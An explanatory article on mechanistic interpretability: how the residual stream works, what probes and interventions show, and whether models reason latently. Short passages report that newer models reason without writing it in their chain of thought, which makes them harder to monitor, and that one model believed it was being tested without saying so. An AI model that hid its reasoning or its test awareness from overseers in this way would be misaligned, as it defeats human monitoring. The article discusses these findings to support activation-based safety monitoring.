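# Reading Concepts from a Language Model's Residual Stream

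## The residual stream, layer by layer

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a score to every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that could come next. Almost all are transformers, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token in the text. At first the list encodes little more than the token itself. The model's layers then add to it one after another, and the final list determines the prediction. Researchers call this running list the residual stream.

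Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs. They study the residual stream because every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it. The text a model writes shows only part of the computation behind it. Can an outside observer extract more of that computation from the stream's intermediate values?

### One prompt from start to finish

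In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model's top answer was "8".

A transformer first splits such a prompt into tokens. If each word is one token, the prompt has eleven positions. The model looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token in a fixed table. This vector, called the embedding, is the first value of the residual stream at that token's position. It doesn't yet depend on the rest of the sentence, so "webs" has the same embedding in every text that contains the word.

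Each layer then does two things. Attention comes first, and it moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, break the work of one head into three steps:

1. At every position, a matrix turns the residual stream into a much shorter "value" vector, often 64 or 128 numbers long.
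2. For the receiving position, the head takes a weighted average of these value vectors.
3. A second matrix expands the average to the full width of the stream, and the head adds the result to the stream at the receiving position.

To set the weights in the average, the head computes a "query" at the receiving position and a "key" at each position it may draw on, scores each query-key pair, and rescales the scores so that they sum to 1. A model that predicts the next token lets a position draw only on itself and earlier positions. In the spider prompt, the vector at "is", where the model makes its prediction, can therefore receive information from all eleven positions, but the vector at "legs" cannot receive any from "webs" because "webs" comes later.

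The other half of the layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works at each position separately. It passes the vector that attention has just updated through a nonlinear function and adds the result to that vector. Attention can bring information from "animal", "spins" and "webs" together at one position, and an MLP block can turn that combination into a new representation, perhaps of a spider.

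For a single position, the whole layer comes to this:

h_(l+1) = h_l + attention output + MLP output

We write h_l for the residual stream on entry to layer l. At each token position, the attention block computes its output from h_l at that position and earlier ones. The MLP block then computes its output from the sum of h_l and the attention output. Each block adds its output to the stream rather than overwriting it, so the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks before it.

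After the last layer the model converts the final vector at "is" into a prediction:

logits = W_U norm(h_final)

The normalisation step, norm, first brings the residual stream vector to a standard scale. In the classic version, it subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. The model then multiplies the result by the unembedding, W_U, a fixed matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives the logits, one score per token, which the softmax function turns into probabilities.

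Most transformers also normalise the stream each time a block reads from it, which the update formula omits. Elhage and colleagues argue that normalisation changes this simple picture little. Apart from the division, the operation is fixed after training and can be merged into the neighbouring weights. The division varies between activations, but it only multiplies the vector by a single number. A block therefore responds to the vector's direction and hardly at all to its length.

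### Directions, with two numbers

Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers and its current value, the activation, was h = (2, 1). Suppose the model also represented "spider" by the direction s = (0.6, 0.8) and "eight" by the direction e = (0.8, −0.6). Both are unit vectors, meaning their length is 1. The dot product of the activation with each direction, found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results, measures how much of that direction the activation contains.

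h · s = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2

h · e = 2 × 0.8 + 1 × (−0.6) = 1

The activation h has a component of 2 along "spider" and 1 along "eight". Its projection onto the "spider" direction s is the component times the direction, 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting this from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is one unit of "eight".

The two directions are perpendicular (their dot product is zero), so a layer can add to one without changing the component along the other. If a layer adds three units of "spider", which is (1.8, 2.4), the stream becomes (3.8, 3.4). The spider component rises from 2 to 5, and the eight component stays at 1. Both entries of the vector change, however, and you couldn't tell from the first entry alone whether the layer had added "spider" or "eight", since either would have raised it.

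Real models do the same arithmetic on vectors with thousands of entries. An attention head scores a query against a key by taking their dot product. The logit for "8" is the dot product of the normalised final vector with the row for "8" in W_U. A wide stream has room for thousands of perpendicular directions, and many more if they can overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition.

### Coordinates and neurons

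A coordinate of the residual stream is one entry in the list, such as the 2 in (2, 1), whereas a neuron is a hidden unit inside an MLP block, with its own input weights, nonlinearity and output weights. People often use "neuron" for any number inside a network, which causes confusion when they discuss transformers.

Suppose a neuron in the toy stream has input weights s and output weights e, and the stream starts again at h = (2, 1). The neuron computes the dot product of its input weights with the stream and gets 2. Its nonlinearity, in the simplest case, replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps positive ones, so it leaves the 2 unchanged. The neuron then adds two units of e, or (1.6, −1.2), and the stream becomes (3.6, −0.2). The spider component is still 2, while the eight component has gone from 1 to 3. The neuron has connected the animal to its number of legs by reading one direction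 and writing another, neither of which lies along a single coordinate.

A layer also usually has more neurons than the residual stream has coordinates, typically four times as many according to Elhage and colleagues. More importantly, a nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which encourages concepts to line up with single neurons during training. No such function acts on the residual stream, because blocks change it only by adding vectors.

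### A shared channel

Because the stream does no processing of its own, Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel. One block writes a vector into it, and any later block can read that vector. Multiplying the earlier block's output weights by the later block's input weights gives what they call virtual weights, which measure how strongly the later block responds to what the earlier one wrote. Blocks can also avoid interfering with each other. A head that handles 64 or 128 dimensions uses a small part of a stream thousands of dimensions wide, so two heads can easily write to parts that don't overlap.

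Whatever a block writes to the residual stream stays there until a later block removes it, so the stream gets crowded. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have 100 neurons for every dimension of the stream, and the later layers have just as many. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components remove what earlier blocks wrote. Some neurons, for example, have output weights that point nearly opposite to their input weights, so they subtract what they detect.

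The detailed analysis in that paper covers only toy models with at most two layers and no MLP blocks, so the channel was at first mostly an assumption for full-sized models. *Talking Heads* later provided evidence from two trained language models. It examines a mechanism that suppresses selected items in a context and finds that earlier layers write the relevant information into a few directions of the stream, from which later layers read it. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, one such channel has only three dimensions.

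### The size of the stream in a current model

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. K3 has 93 layers and a residual stream 7,168 numbers wide, according to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026). The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro is based on K3 and accepts about a million tokens at once, according to 问舟's report for a Chinese technology news site, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026). Nemotron-3.5-Super, another open model, has a narrower residual stream, which *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026) lists as 4,096 numbers wide.

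K3 produces one activation per layer at each position, for a total of 93 activations, or 666,624 numbers. It would produce about 7.3 million numbers for the eleven tokens of the spider prompt, which it answers with a single digit, and about 670 billion for a million-token context.

Anyone with enough hardware can record these numbers for K3, because its weights are public. For a proprietary model, outsiders depend on what the company shares. Open-weight models are not far behind proprietary ones, though. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on December 3.

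K3 also departs from the plain update formula by using attention residuals. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) describes these as connections across layers with a learned score for how much each contributes. The model divides its 93 layers into eight groups. Before each attention or MLP block, it uses these scores to combine the running sum of the current group with stored summaries of the finished groups and the original embedding, at most nine vectors in all. DeepSeek V4 widens the residual path instead, and GLM-5.3-Flash runs four streams in parallel and mixes them with weights that depend on the input. In such models, "the residual stream at layer 40" could refer to more than one vector, so experimenters have to specify which one they recorded. The plain sum is still the usual starting point, and Anthropic's researchers describe the stream this way in their work on Claude.

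### What the text leaves out

In the spider exchange, the word "spider" appears in neither the eleven-word prompt nor the answer, "8". The model may have identified the animal and then recalled how many legs it has, or it may only have learned that "8" tends to follow talk of legs and webs. The text is consistent with both explanations. The vectors computed between the prompt and the answer could show which is right, but it is hard to find out what they contain because people can't interpret raw activations by looking at them.

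A model's hidden steps matter little when the question is about spiders, but they matter more when they bear on whether the model is behaving as its developers intend. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a chain of thought that developers read to check for trouble. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning in the chain of thought. Lindsey also cited an OpenAI report that found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor through its written reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

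Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly towards a complete account of how networks compute. According to Lindsey, it now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect activations directly. The team is describing its own priorities and has a stake in the value of this work, but OpenAI's finding also supports inspecting activations. So does the *Technical primer* (2026), in which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that some of the best current ways of monitoring AI may become less effective.

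Some evidence already suggests that the written record can miss what a model believes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained models to describe activations in words and used them to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They report cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. They checked their case studies with independent methods, which matters because their training procedure does not directly reward a description for being faithful.

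In interpretability, a probe is usually a classifier that researchers train on labelled activations to answer a question they have chosen in advance. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the Hugging Face website, gives the example "is the language Spanish?". A linear probe answers with a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, which is a dot product with a learned direction. The verb "probe" is broader and can mean examining the residual stream by any method. This includes using a lens, which turns an activation into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens, although a lens is not a probe in the narrower sense.

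## Present, readable, used: three meanings of "encodes"

Suppose a linear probe finds "spider" in the activation at the last word of the prompt about the animal that spins webs. A researcher might report that the activation encodes "spider". That could mean any of three things:

- The information is present: some function of the activation recovers it. Any function will do, even a lookup table with an entry for every possible activation.
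- The information is readable: a decoder from a stated simple family recovers it, including on inputs outside the decoder's training data. The usual family is linear probes.
- The information is used: changing it changes what the model does in the way the concept predicts. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the activation should change the answer from "8" to "6".

The definition of use needs the words "in the way the concept predicts" because almost any large change to an activation makes the output worse. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* discusses a model continuing "the man with the children". The model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If an experimenter removes the information that the subject is singular, the two probabilities should move towards 50% each. A switch to 99% "was" would also make the output worse, but "was" is still singular,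 so the switch would not be evidence that the model uses number.

A claim that a concept is readable has to specify the test as well as the decoder. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes for bracket nesting depth still put unfamiliar sequences in roughly the right order, but their depth estimates were worse than guessing the average in every case.

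### Presence is cheap

Several parts of a transformer discard information. Normalisation removes a vector's scale, for example, so one might expect different prompts to end in the same activation. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost never happens. Their theorem covers transformers that predict the next token, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. The weights start at random values from a continuous distribution, and training takes any finite number of gradient descent steps of size between 0 and 1. Then, with probability 1,

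s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

Here s and s′ are prompts, θ stands for the trained weights, and r is the final activation at the last token. Mathematicians call such a one-to-one map injective.

The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their activations as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with zero volume, which a random draw has zero probability of hitting. A single choice of weights that gives the two prompts different activations rules out the first case. If the prompts differ at the last token, the last activation can copy that token's embedding, and if they differ earlier, one attention head can attend to the first difference. The result still holds after training because a gradient step cannot map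 a region with positive volume into a set with zero volume. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to each layer separately.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and counted a pair as a collision if its activations were less than 0.000001 apart. They found none. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

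Their algorithm SIPIT turns activations back into text. It works from left to right, trying candidates for the next token until one produces the given activation. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in an average of 28 seconds each. But SIPIT needs the activations at every position of a layer. The theorem implies that the last activation alone would be enough to identify the text, so the text counts as present there even without an efficient way to recover it.

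Anyone who can recover the prompt can compute whatever follows from it, such as whether it has an even number of letters. The number of legs on the animal is also present as soon as the last position has received information from the whole prompt, provided the decoder supplies the necessary facts about animals. The presence of "spider" therefore doesn't show whether the model has identified the animal. For the same reason, a failed probe doesn't show that information is missing, although researchers often draw that conclusion, according to Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021).

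The theorem applies only to prompts. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that a transformer is not invertible over all the vectors one could feed it. Two tokens with identical embeddings would also cause collisions. Von Strauss's proof does not cover gradient clipping or low-precision training, and both proofs assume real numbers of unlimited precision. In tests on LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found no collisions at full or 8-bit precision but a small number after rounding activations to 4 bits.

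Collisions must exist in practice because there are more possible prompts than possible activations. If K3 stores each of an activation's 7,168 numbers in 16 bits, the activation can take at most 2^114,688 values. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the size of Llama 3.1's, each token needs about 17 bits, so there are about 2^119,000 possible prompts of 7,000 tokens. Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, which helps explain why tests on ordinary text don't find collisions.

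### Usable information

Because the presence criterion is so easy to meet, a useful measure of information has to limit the decoder. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages. In Shannon's information theory, these contain as much information about the enemy's plans as the originals do, because unlimited computation could decrypt them, even though someone who can't break the code learns almost nothing from them.

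Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family V of permitted predictors:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average error any predictor in V can achieve when predicting Y without X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with X. The error on each prediction is −log of the probability the predictor assigned to the correct value. If V contains every possible function, the formula gives Shannon's mutual information. With linear predictors and a fixed spread of errors, it gives the total variance multiplied by R², the share of variance explained.

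For example, a stream might have three numbers, where the first two are each 1 or −1 at random and the third always starts at 0. The concept is "the first two numbers are equal". An unrestricted decoder gets the full bit of information, but a linear probe gets none, because no weighted sum separates (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the probe's error is lowest if it gives a probability of 50% every time.

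We now add an MLP block with two neurons. One adds the first two numbers, the other adds their negatives, and each replaces a negative result with zero. Both write to the third coordinate, which becomes 2 if the numbers are equal and 0 if they differ. A linear probe can now recover the whole bit. The block added no Shannon information, since computation never can, but it raised the usable information from 0 to 1 bit. Much of what a transformer's layers do may be making information usable in this way.

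For an extreme version of the same case, suppose someone encrypts every activation with a strong cipher and a fixed key. "Spider" is still present, because the decryption function can recover it, but no linear probe will find it. If a later layer contained the key, the model could use "spider" even though the probe can't read it.

Limiting the decoder also makes the quantity measurable. Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate for a bounded linear family of decoders falls within a known distance of the true value, and that this distance shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. If the family is very rich, a good score may only mean that the decoder has memorised its data.

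### Readable before any training

A decoder can also succeed on a network that has learned nothing. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) examined a small transformer that designs molecules. Linear probes predicted the properties of 32,054 molecules from the trained network's vectors and from those of a network with the same architecture but random weights. The random network's scores were within 0.036 of the trained network's on every property. On drug-likeness, the scores were 0.581 and 0.586. Only the trained network could design good molecules, but these probes couldn't detect what it had learned.

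*Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports a similar result for Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. Even before Pythia's first training step, probes scored 0.86 to 0.89 on three sets of numeric questions. This is probably because each number has its own token with its own random embedding, which the untrained network mixes with others but doesn't erase. The probe can then learn a value for each number from its labelled examples and do the comparison itself.

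Some decoders find few concepts in random networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for concepts in single coordinates. None of 175 candidates reached the paper's threshold in untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and 11 did in an untrained Mistral 7B. A linear probe can combine thousands of coordinates, so it has far more ways to find a pattern that training didn't create.

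An untrained copy of the model is therefore a useful baseline for any probe. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures the usable information that an activation adds to a chosen baseline. If the baseline is the token's own embedding, a probe gets no credit for looking up the token. Control tasks test how much a probe can memorise by giving it arbitrary labels to learn.

### Readable but not used

In the two-number stream from the previous section, h = (2, 1) had a component of 2 along "spider". Suppose every later head and neuron, and every row of the unembedding, is perpendicular to that direction. A probe can still read the 2, but the model no longer uses it, so doubling it doesn't change the answer, apart from a slight rescaling when the model normalises the stream.

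Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found something close to this in trained transformers. They trained three ten-layer models to find a digit of a number N written in base B, where D is the digit's position from the right. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the answer is 15. The textbook method is to compute B^D, divide N by it, round down, and take the remainder after dividing by B. The models answered 99.83% of new combinations correctly. At the position of D in the prompt, linear probes recovered B^D perfectly and the quotient N/B^D with an R² of 0.96, so it looked as though the models had learned the textbook method.

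Darade and Thorat then replaced what the answer positions receive from D's position with what they would receive in a different prompt. When the second prompt differed only in N or only in B, every answer stayed the same, even though these changes alter the quotient. When it differed only in D, the models switched to the second prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The answer positions were therefore using D from that position, not the quotient. The models are tiny and the swap tests only one route, though the probes had made that route look the most promising. A wider search also found that N, B and D travel to the answer mostly separately. The quotient was substantially readable even before training, which suggests that much of the probe's success did not come from what the models had learned.

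Language models also contain information they don't use. In one setting in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer found the right answer in 73.9% of the trials that the model got wrong, 37 times the chance rate.

A model can also use information that a linear probe can barely read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the activations at the objects' positions influenced the answer, although a linear probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, the count was easy to read from the activations at those positions, but they did not influence the answer. Even when a model uses a concept, a probe can find the wrong direction for it. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tests probes for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B. Earlier work had found a direction that changes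 the model's answer, so if moving the activations along a probe's direction doesn't change it, the probe has missed a direction that exists.

### From activations to logits

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much unneeded information survives to a model's output. They showed three vision-language models, which take images as well as text, scenes of three to ten simple objects. They asked each model whether a certain object, such as a blue sphere, was in the image, and told it to reply in one word. They then trained linear probes to recover other facts about the scene.

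The results below are for Qwen3-VL-8B. L is the number of layers in a model, and the three models had between 33 and 41.

| What the probe received | Colour of the object (accuracy) | Size of the object (accuracy) | Number of other objects (average error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Activation at the best layer | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| The "yes" and "no" logits | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
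| The 2L highest final logits | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.27 |
| The 15L highest final logits | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

Probes recovered little beyond the answer from the "yes" and "no" logits alone, but with a few dozen more logits they recovered the object's colour about as well as from the best activation. They could recover such attributes even when the question hadn't mentioned them, though less accurately. Logits are a linear function of the normalised final activation, and a vocabulary normally has many more tokens than the stream has coordinates. The full set of logits would therefore usually be enough to reconstruct that activation, but it is surprising that the probes needed so few.

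This matters for privacy because many companies let customers see the top 20 logits. When Fedzechkina and colleagues hid all but those 20, the best accuracy on colour fell to 0.48, still four times the baseline. They describe the activations as an "oracle" for the whole scene, which slightly overstates the result because two of the four background attributes reached accuracies of only 0.67 and 0.65 for Qwen, where guessing gives 0.50. The probes also show only that the information is readable. An object's colour may well affect the model's answer to a question about a blue sphere, but testing that would require an intervention.

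### Why interventions need a limit too

Changing an activation is a stricter test than reading it, but allowing any decoder is still unsafe, even when an intervention confirms the result. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, which studies causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a given algorithm.

One of their tasks uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order in which the names appear, and it picks a name accordingly. The test goes as follows:

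1. Run the network on two sentences and record an activation from each.
2. Pass both activations through an invertible function, the alignment map, which is supposed to gather the variable into one block of numbers.
3. Copy that block from the second sentence to the first, reverse the map, and let the network finish.
4. Check whether its answer matches the algorithm's answer after the same swap.

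The theorem states that if the alignment map can be any function, a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network. It assumes that the set of inputs is countable, that each layer is one-to-one, that each layer has, for every output, an activation that produces it, that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and that the network solves the task. Nikolaou and colleagues later proved a version of the one-to-one assumption for trained language models. Roughly, because activations identify their inputs, the map can compute the algorithm's answer and then select an activation that produces it. A perfect map therefore doesn't show that the network implements the algorithm, since the map itself may be doing the computation.

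Maps like this can also be learned in practice. With a sufficiently complex map, Sutter and colleagues perfectly aligned the algorithm with Pythia models that had random weights. They also aligned it with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only when the model was fully trained. The complex maps passed tests on new sentences, but scored much lower when the test used names absent from their training data. An ordinary held-out test is therefore too weak, but a test on new kinds of input can catch some false alignments.

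### Is the linear limit arbitrary?

Some limit is necessary, but it is less clear why it should be linearity. Networks compute nonlinear functions, and Sutter and colleagues point out that there is no prior reason to expect networks to store information linearly. Researchers have found concepts that appear to be stored in other ways. They might choose a linear limit just because linear tools are convenient. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps in the name task because the linear score rises with the model's ability, but they admit that they can't formally justify this intuition. Their linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

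Harding reasonably argues that a probe should stand in for the later layers of the model, so the right family of probes contains whatever decoders those layers could plausibly implement. On this view, linearity is an assumption that evidence about a particular model can overturn. The architecture gives the assumption some support, since every attention head and MLP neuron starts by taking weighted sums of the stream's coordinates. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) also uses the architecture to explain why linear methods succeed so often.

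But the later layers can do more than a linear probe. In the three-number example, a single MLP block with two neurons extracted a bit that no linear probe could read. If a linear probe succeeds, a later layer could probably extract the same information in one step, but a probe's failure is much weaker evidence that the later layers can't.

### Representations that can be wrong

Philosophers of cognitive science usually require that a representation can be wrong, as well as that it carries information and is used. Smoke carries information about fire, and people use it to find fires, but smoke can't be wrong about fire. Representations are also supposed to explain a system's failures as well as its successes. Harding's third criterion is therefore that an activation that represents a property must be able to misrepresent it.

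Harding illustrates this with BERT, an early language model from Google. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that its activation represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher changes the activation until all plausible decoders classify the word as a noun, while changing other properties as little as possible. If BERT then assigns the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the original activation had misrepresented the word. An activation with no information about parts of speech wouldn't misrepresent anything, so there would be nothing to correct.

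The test helps interpret probes. When a probe finds "verb" where the right answer is "noun", either the probe has misread the activation or the activation is wrong. If correcting the activation improves the model's output in the expected way, it is more likely that the activation was wrong.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the criterion, arguing that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success at a particular task. It also objects that defining representation relative to a task, as Harding does, makes the resulting explanations less general. Harding accepts the restriction to tasks and offers the three criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, without claiming that they are strictly necessary or sufficient.

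## The argument that intermediate activations hold readable concepts

There is a general reason to expect readable concepts in a transformer's activations, even before anyone trains a probe. It starts from the way transformers work:

1. Some correct answers depend on an intermediate result that appears in neither the prompt nor the output.
2. Later layers can receive that result only through the residual stream, either at the same position or, by attention, at earlier ones.
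3. Every later block begins with a linear map of the normalised stream, so the result must be in a form that such maps can pick up.
4. The model uses the same weights in every context, so the form should be stable.

An observer who learns the form from some examples should therefore be able to read the result in others, which would make the result readable in the previous section's sense. In the spider prompt, the intermediate result is "spider". The first two premises hold up well. The weakest parts of the argument are the inferences marked by "so" in the third and fourth premises.

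### Steps or shortcuts?

If a model answers "8" from a memorised association, there is no intermediate result to read. Researchers have studied this problem with two-hop questions, which combine two facts through a "bridge" entity that the question doesn't name. The model must answer without writing out its reasoning.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested LLaMA-2 models on 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the singer is Stevie Wonder. They applied the unembedding to the activation at the end of the singer's description to get a score for the first token of "Stevie Wonder". In later layers, this score was higher in about 70% of cases than when the prompt described someone else, such as the singer of "Thriller". They then changed the activation to raise the score, and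 in 60% of cases the model's prediction moved closer to its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Both effects occurred in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. The first effect was more common in larger models, but the second was not.

When a question combines two real facts, the model's training text may already contain the answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, therefore taught models invented facts. After learning who Russ's spouse was and where that spouse was born, the models recalled each fact perfectly, but they did no better than chance when asked where "Russ's spouse" was born. They did better when the second fact was real. For example, Llama 3 8B learned that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, and was then asked what year that person's favourite language was released.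 It answered about 20% of such questions correctly, and its original training could not have provided a shortcut because the people didn't exist.

That is enough to establish the premise, which concerns only some answers. But Balesni and colleagues cite an analysis that found both shortcuts and real steps in the same model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Newer models combine facts more often. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested models with questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?". The questions joined unrelated facts and had many possible answers, so always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. They also left out descriptions that work almost like names, such as "17th US president". GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of those and 34% of the three-hop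 questions. No model did much better than chance on four hops. Gemini's results are slightly uncertain because Greenblatt couldn't switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt marked any response that showed reasoning as wrong, but some reasoning may have stayed hidden.

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, October 2026) reported a similar decline for open models. It counted a question only if the model knew every fact in it. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models still answered only 37–64% of two-hop questions from memory, and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops. When the prompt supplied the facts, under invented names and mixed with decoys, the same models scored at least 94% on questions with up to three hops. Neither test includes the strongest current models, and Lindsey's account of Claude Mythos 5.2 suggests that they can do more reasoning without writing it down.

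Small models often can't combine facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a puzzle of seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three link other people to those years, and the last asks for a birth year. Most models scored near 33.3%, the same as guessing, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports that models could name a person's friend and give the friend's birthday, but rarely gave "the birthday of X's friend" for people absent from their two-hop training.

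A correct answer therefore doesn't show that there was an intermediate result, and researchers have to check case by case. One way is to change the suspected result and see whether the answer changes to match, as Anthropic's researchers did when they swapped "spider" for "ant". *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that takes images. The model was shown a Canadian flag and asked which region contains the country's capital, and it answered "Ottawa, Ontario". When researchers changed the country-related part of its activations but kept the flag and question the same, it answered "Athens, Attica". If the model had only memorised a link from the flag to Ontario, changing the country should not have produced the matching Greek region.

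### Results spread over many positions

The second premise follows from the layout of a standard transformer. Blocks get information about the prompt only from the residual stream, so if one block looks up the first fact and a later block looks up the second, the stream must carry the bridge between them. Balesni and colleagues point out that the order of the blocks matters too. If a model stores the first fact in its 20th block and the second in its 10th, it identifies the bridge too late to look up the second fact.

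The premise doesn't cover a result that one block both computes and uses, since the block never has to write it to the stream. The premise also doesn't imply that the whole result sits at one position. A model might spread a result over many positions and retrieve it at later tokens from the cache, which holds the keys and values of earlier tokens. An observer who reads only the last position could then miss it.

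In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) studied an extreme case of this by decoding activations at meaningless filler tokens. They asked DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" and put filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. On a task with systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61%, so the models were evidently using the extra positions to compute. In the addition task, the first number was easiest to decode at the early dots and the second at later ones. In correct runs, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both numbers could usually still be decoded, but the sum could not.

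To test whether the answers depended on these positions, Brauer and colleagues paired questions that added the same number to different facts. They then copied the cached keys and values at 100 dots from the first question to the second. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers. It became the model's answer in 13% of cases, so the cache influenced the answer but did not fully determine it.

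However, anything in the cache was in the residual stream first, because each layer computes its keys and values from the normalised stream at each position. Brauer and colleagues recovered the right intermediate value from the stream in 82–94% of cases, without labelled examples. They decoded candidate tokens at every layer and dot, combined the results, and had another language model choose among the top 50. Their tasks had clear intermediate values with obvious names, which made decoding easier than it would be for a vague plan or a suspicion.

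When results are spread over positions, an observer must therefore read many activations together. For Kimi K3, these include the stored summaries of earlier groups of layers.

### What a linear first step guarantees

We can write any later block as F(W norm(h)), where h is the stream, W is the block's input weights and F is everything the block does afterwards. If two activations give the same W norm(h) for every later block and for the unembedding, the rest of the model processes them identically at that position. So if a difference between two activations affects the answer, at least one of these linear maps must preserve it.

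Requiring a concept to survive the map W is a weak constraint. An MLP block usually has more neurons than the stream has coordinates, so its W can easily preserve everything in the normalised stream, in which case the requirement rules out nothing. An attention head is more restrictive because its vectors have far fewer coordinates than the stream, but a layer has many heads.

The nonlinearity that follows can also extract information that no single direction holds. In the previous section's three-number example, two neurons computed whether two numbers were equal, although no weighted sum of the numbers gives the answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found signs of nonlinear reading in a small transformer trained on made-up facts. They fitted a linear map from the activation after layer 5 to the final activation. The map was almost perfect for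 questions about a single fact but clearly worse for two-hop questions, where the upper layers still had to combine the bridge with the second relation.

The premise supports only a limit on how complex a probe needs to be. An MLP block applies a linear map, a simple nonlinearity and another linear map. A probe with one hidden layer of the same width could compute anything the block computes, so a fairly small network can read any result that an MLP block can use, though a linear probe might not. The unembedding and the attention heads come closer to reading linearly. The unembedding applies a linear map after the final normalisation, and an attention head, once it has set its weights, moves a linear function of the normalised stream from one position to another.

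### Does the form stay the same?

The model uses the same weights for every prompt. If it stored "spider" one way in riddles and another way in recipes, it would need separate weights to read each version, so a model with limited capacity should do better with a single form. This makes a stable form likely but not necessary. The reasoning applies to one layer at a time, because each layer has its own weights.

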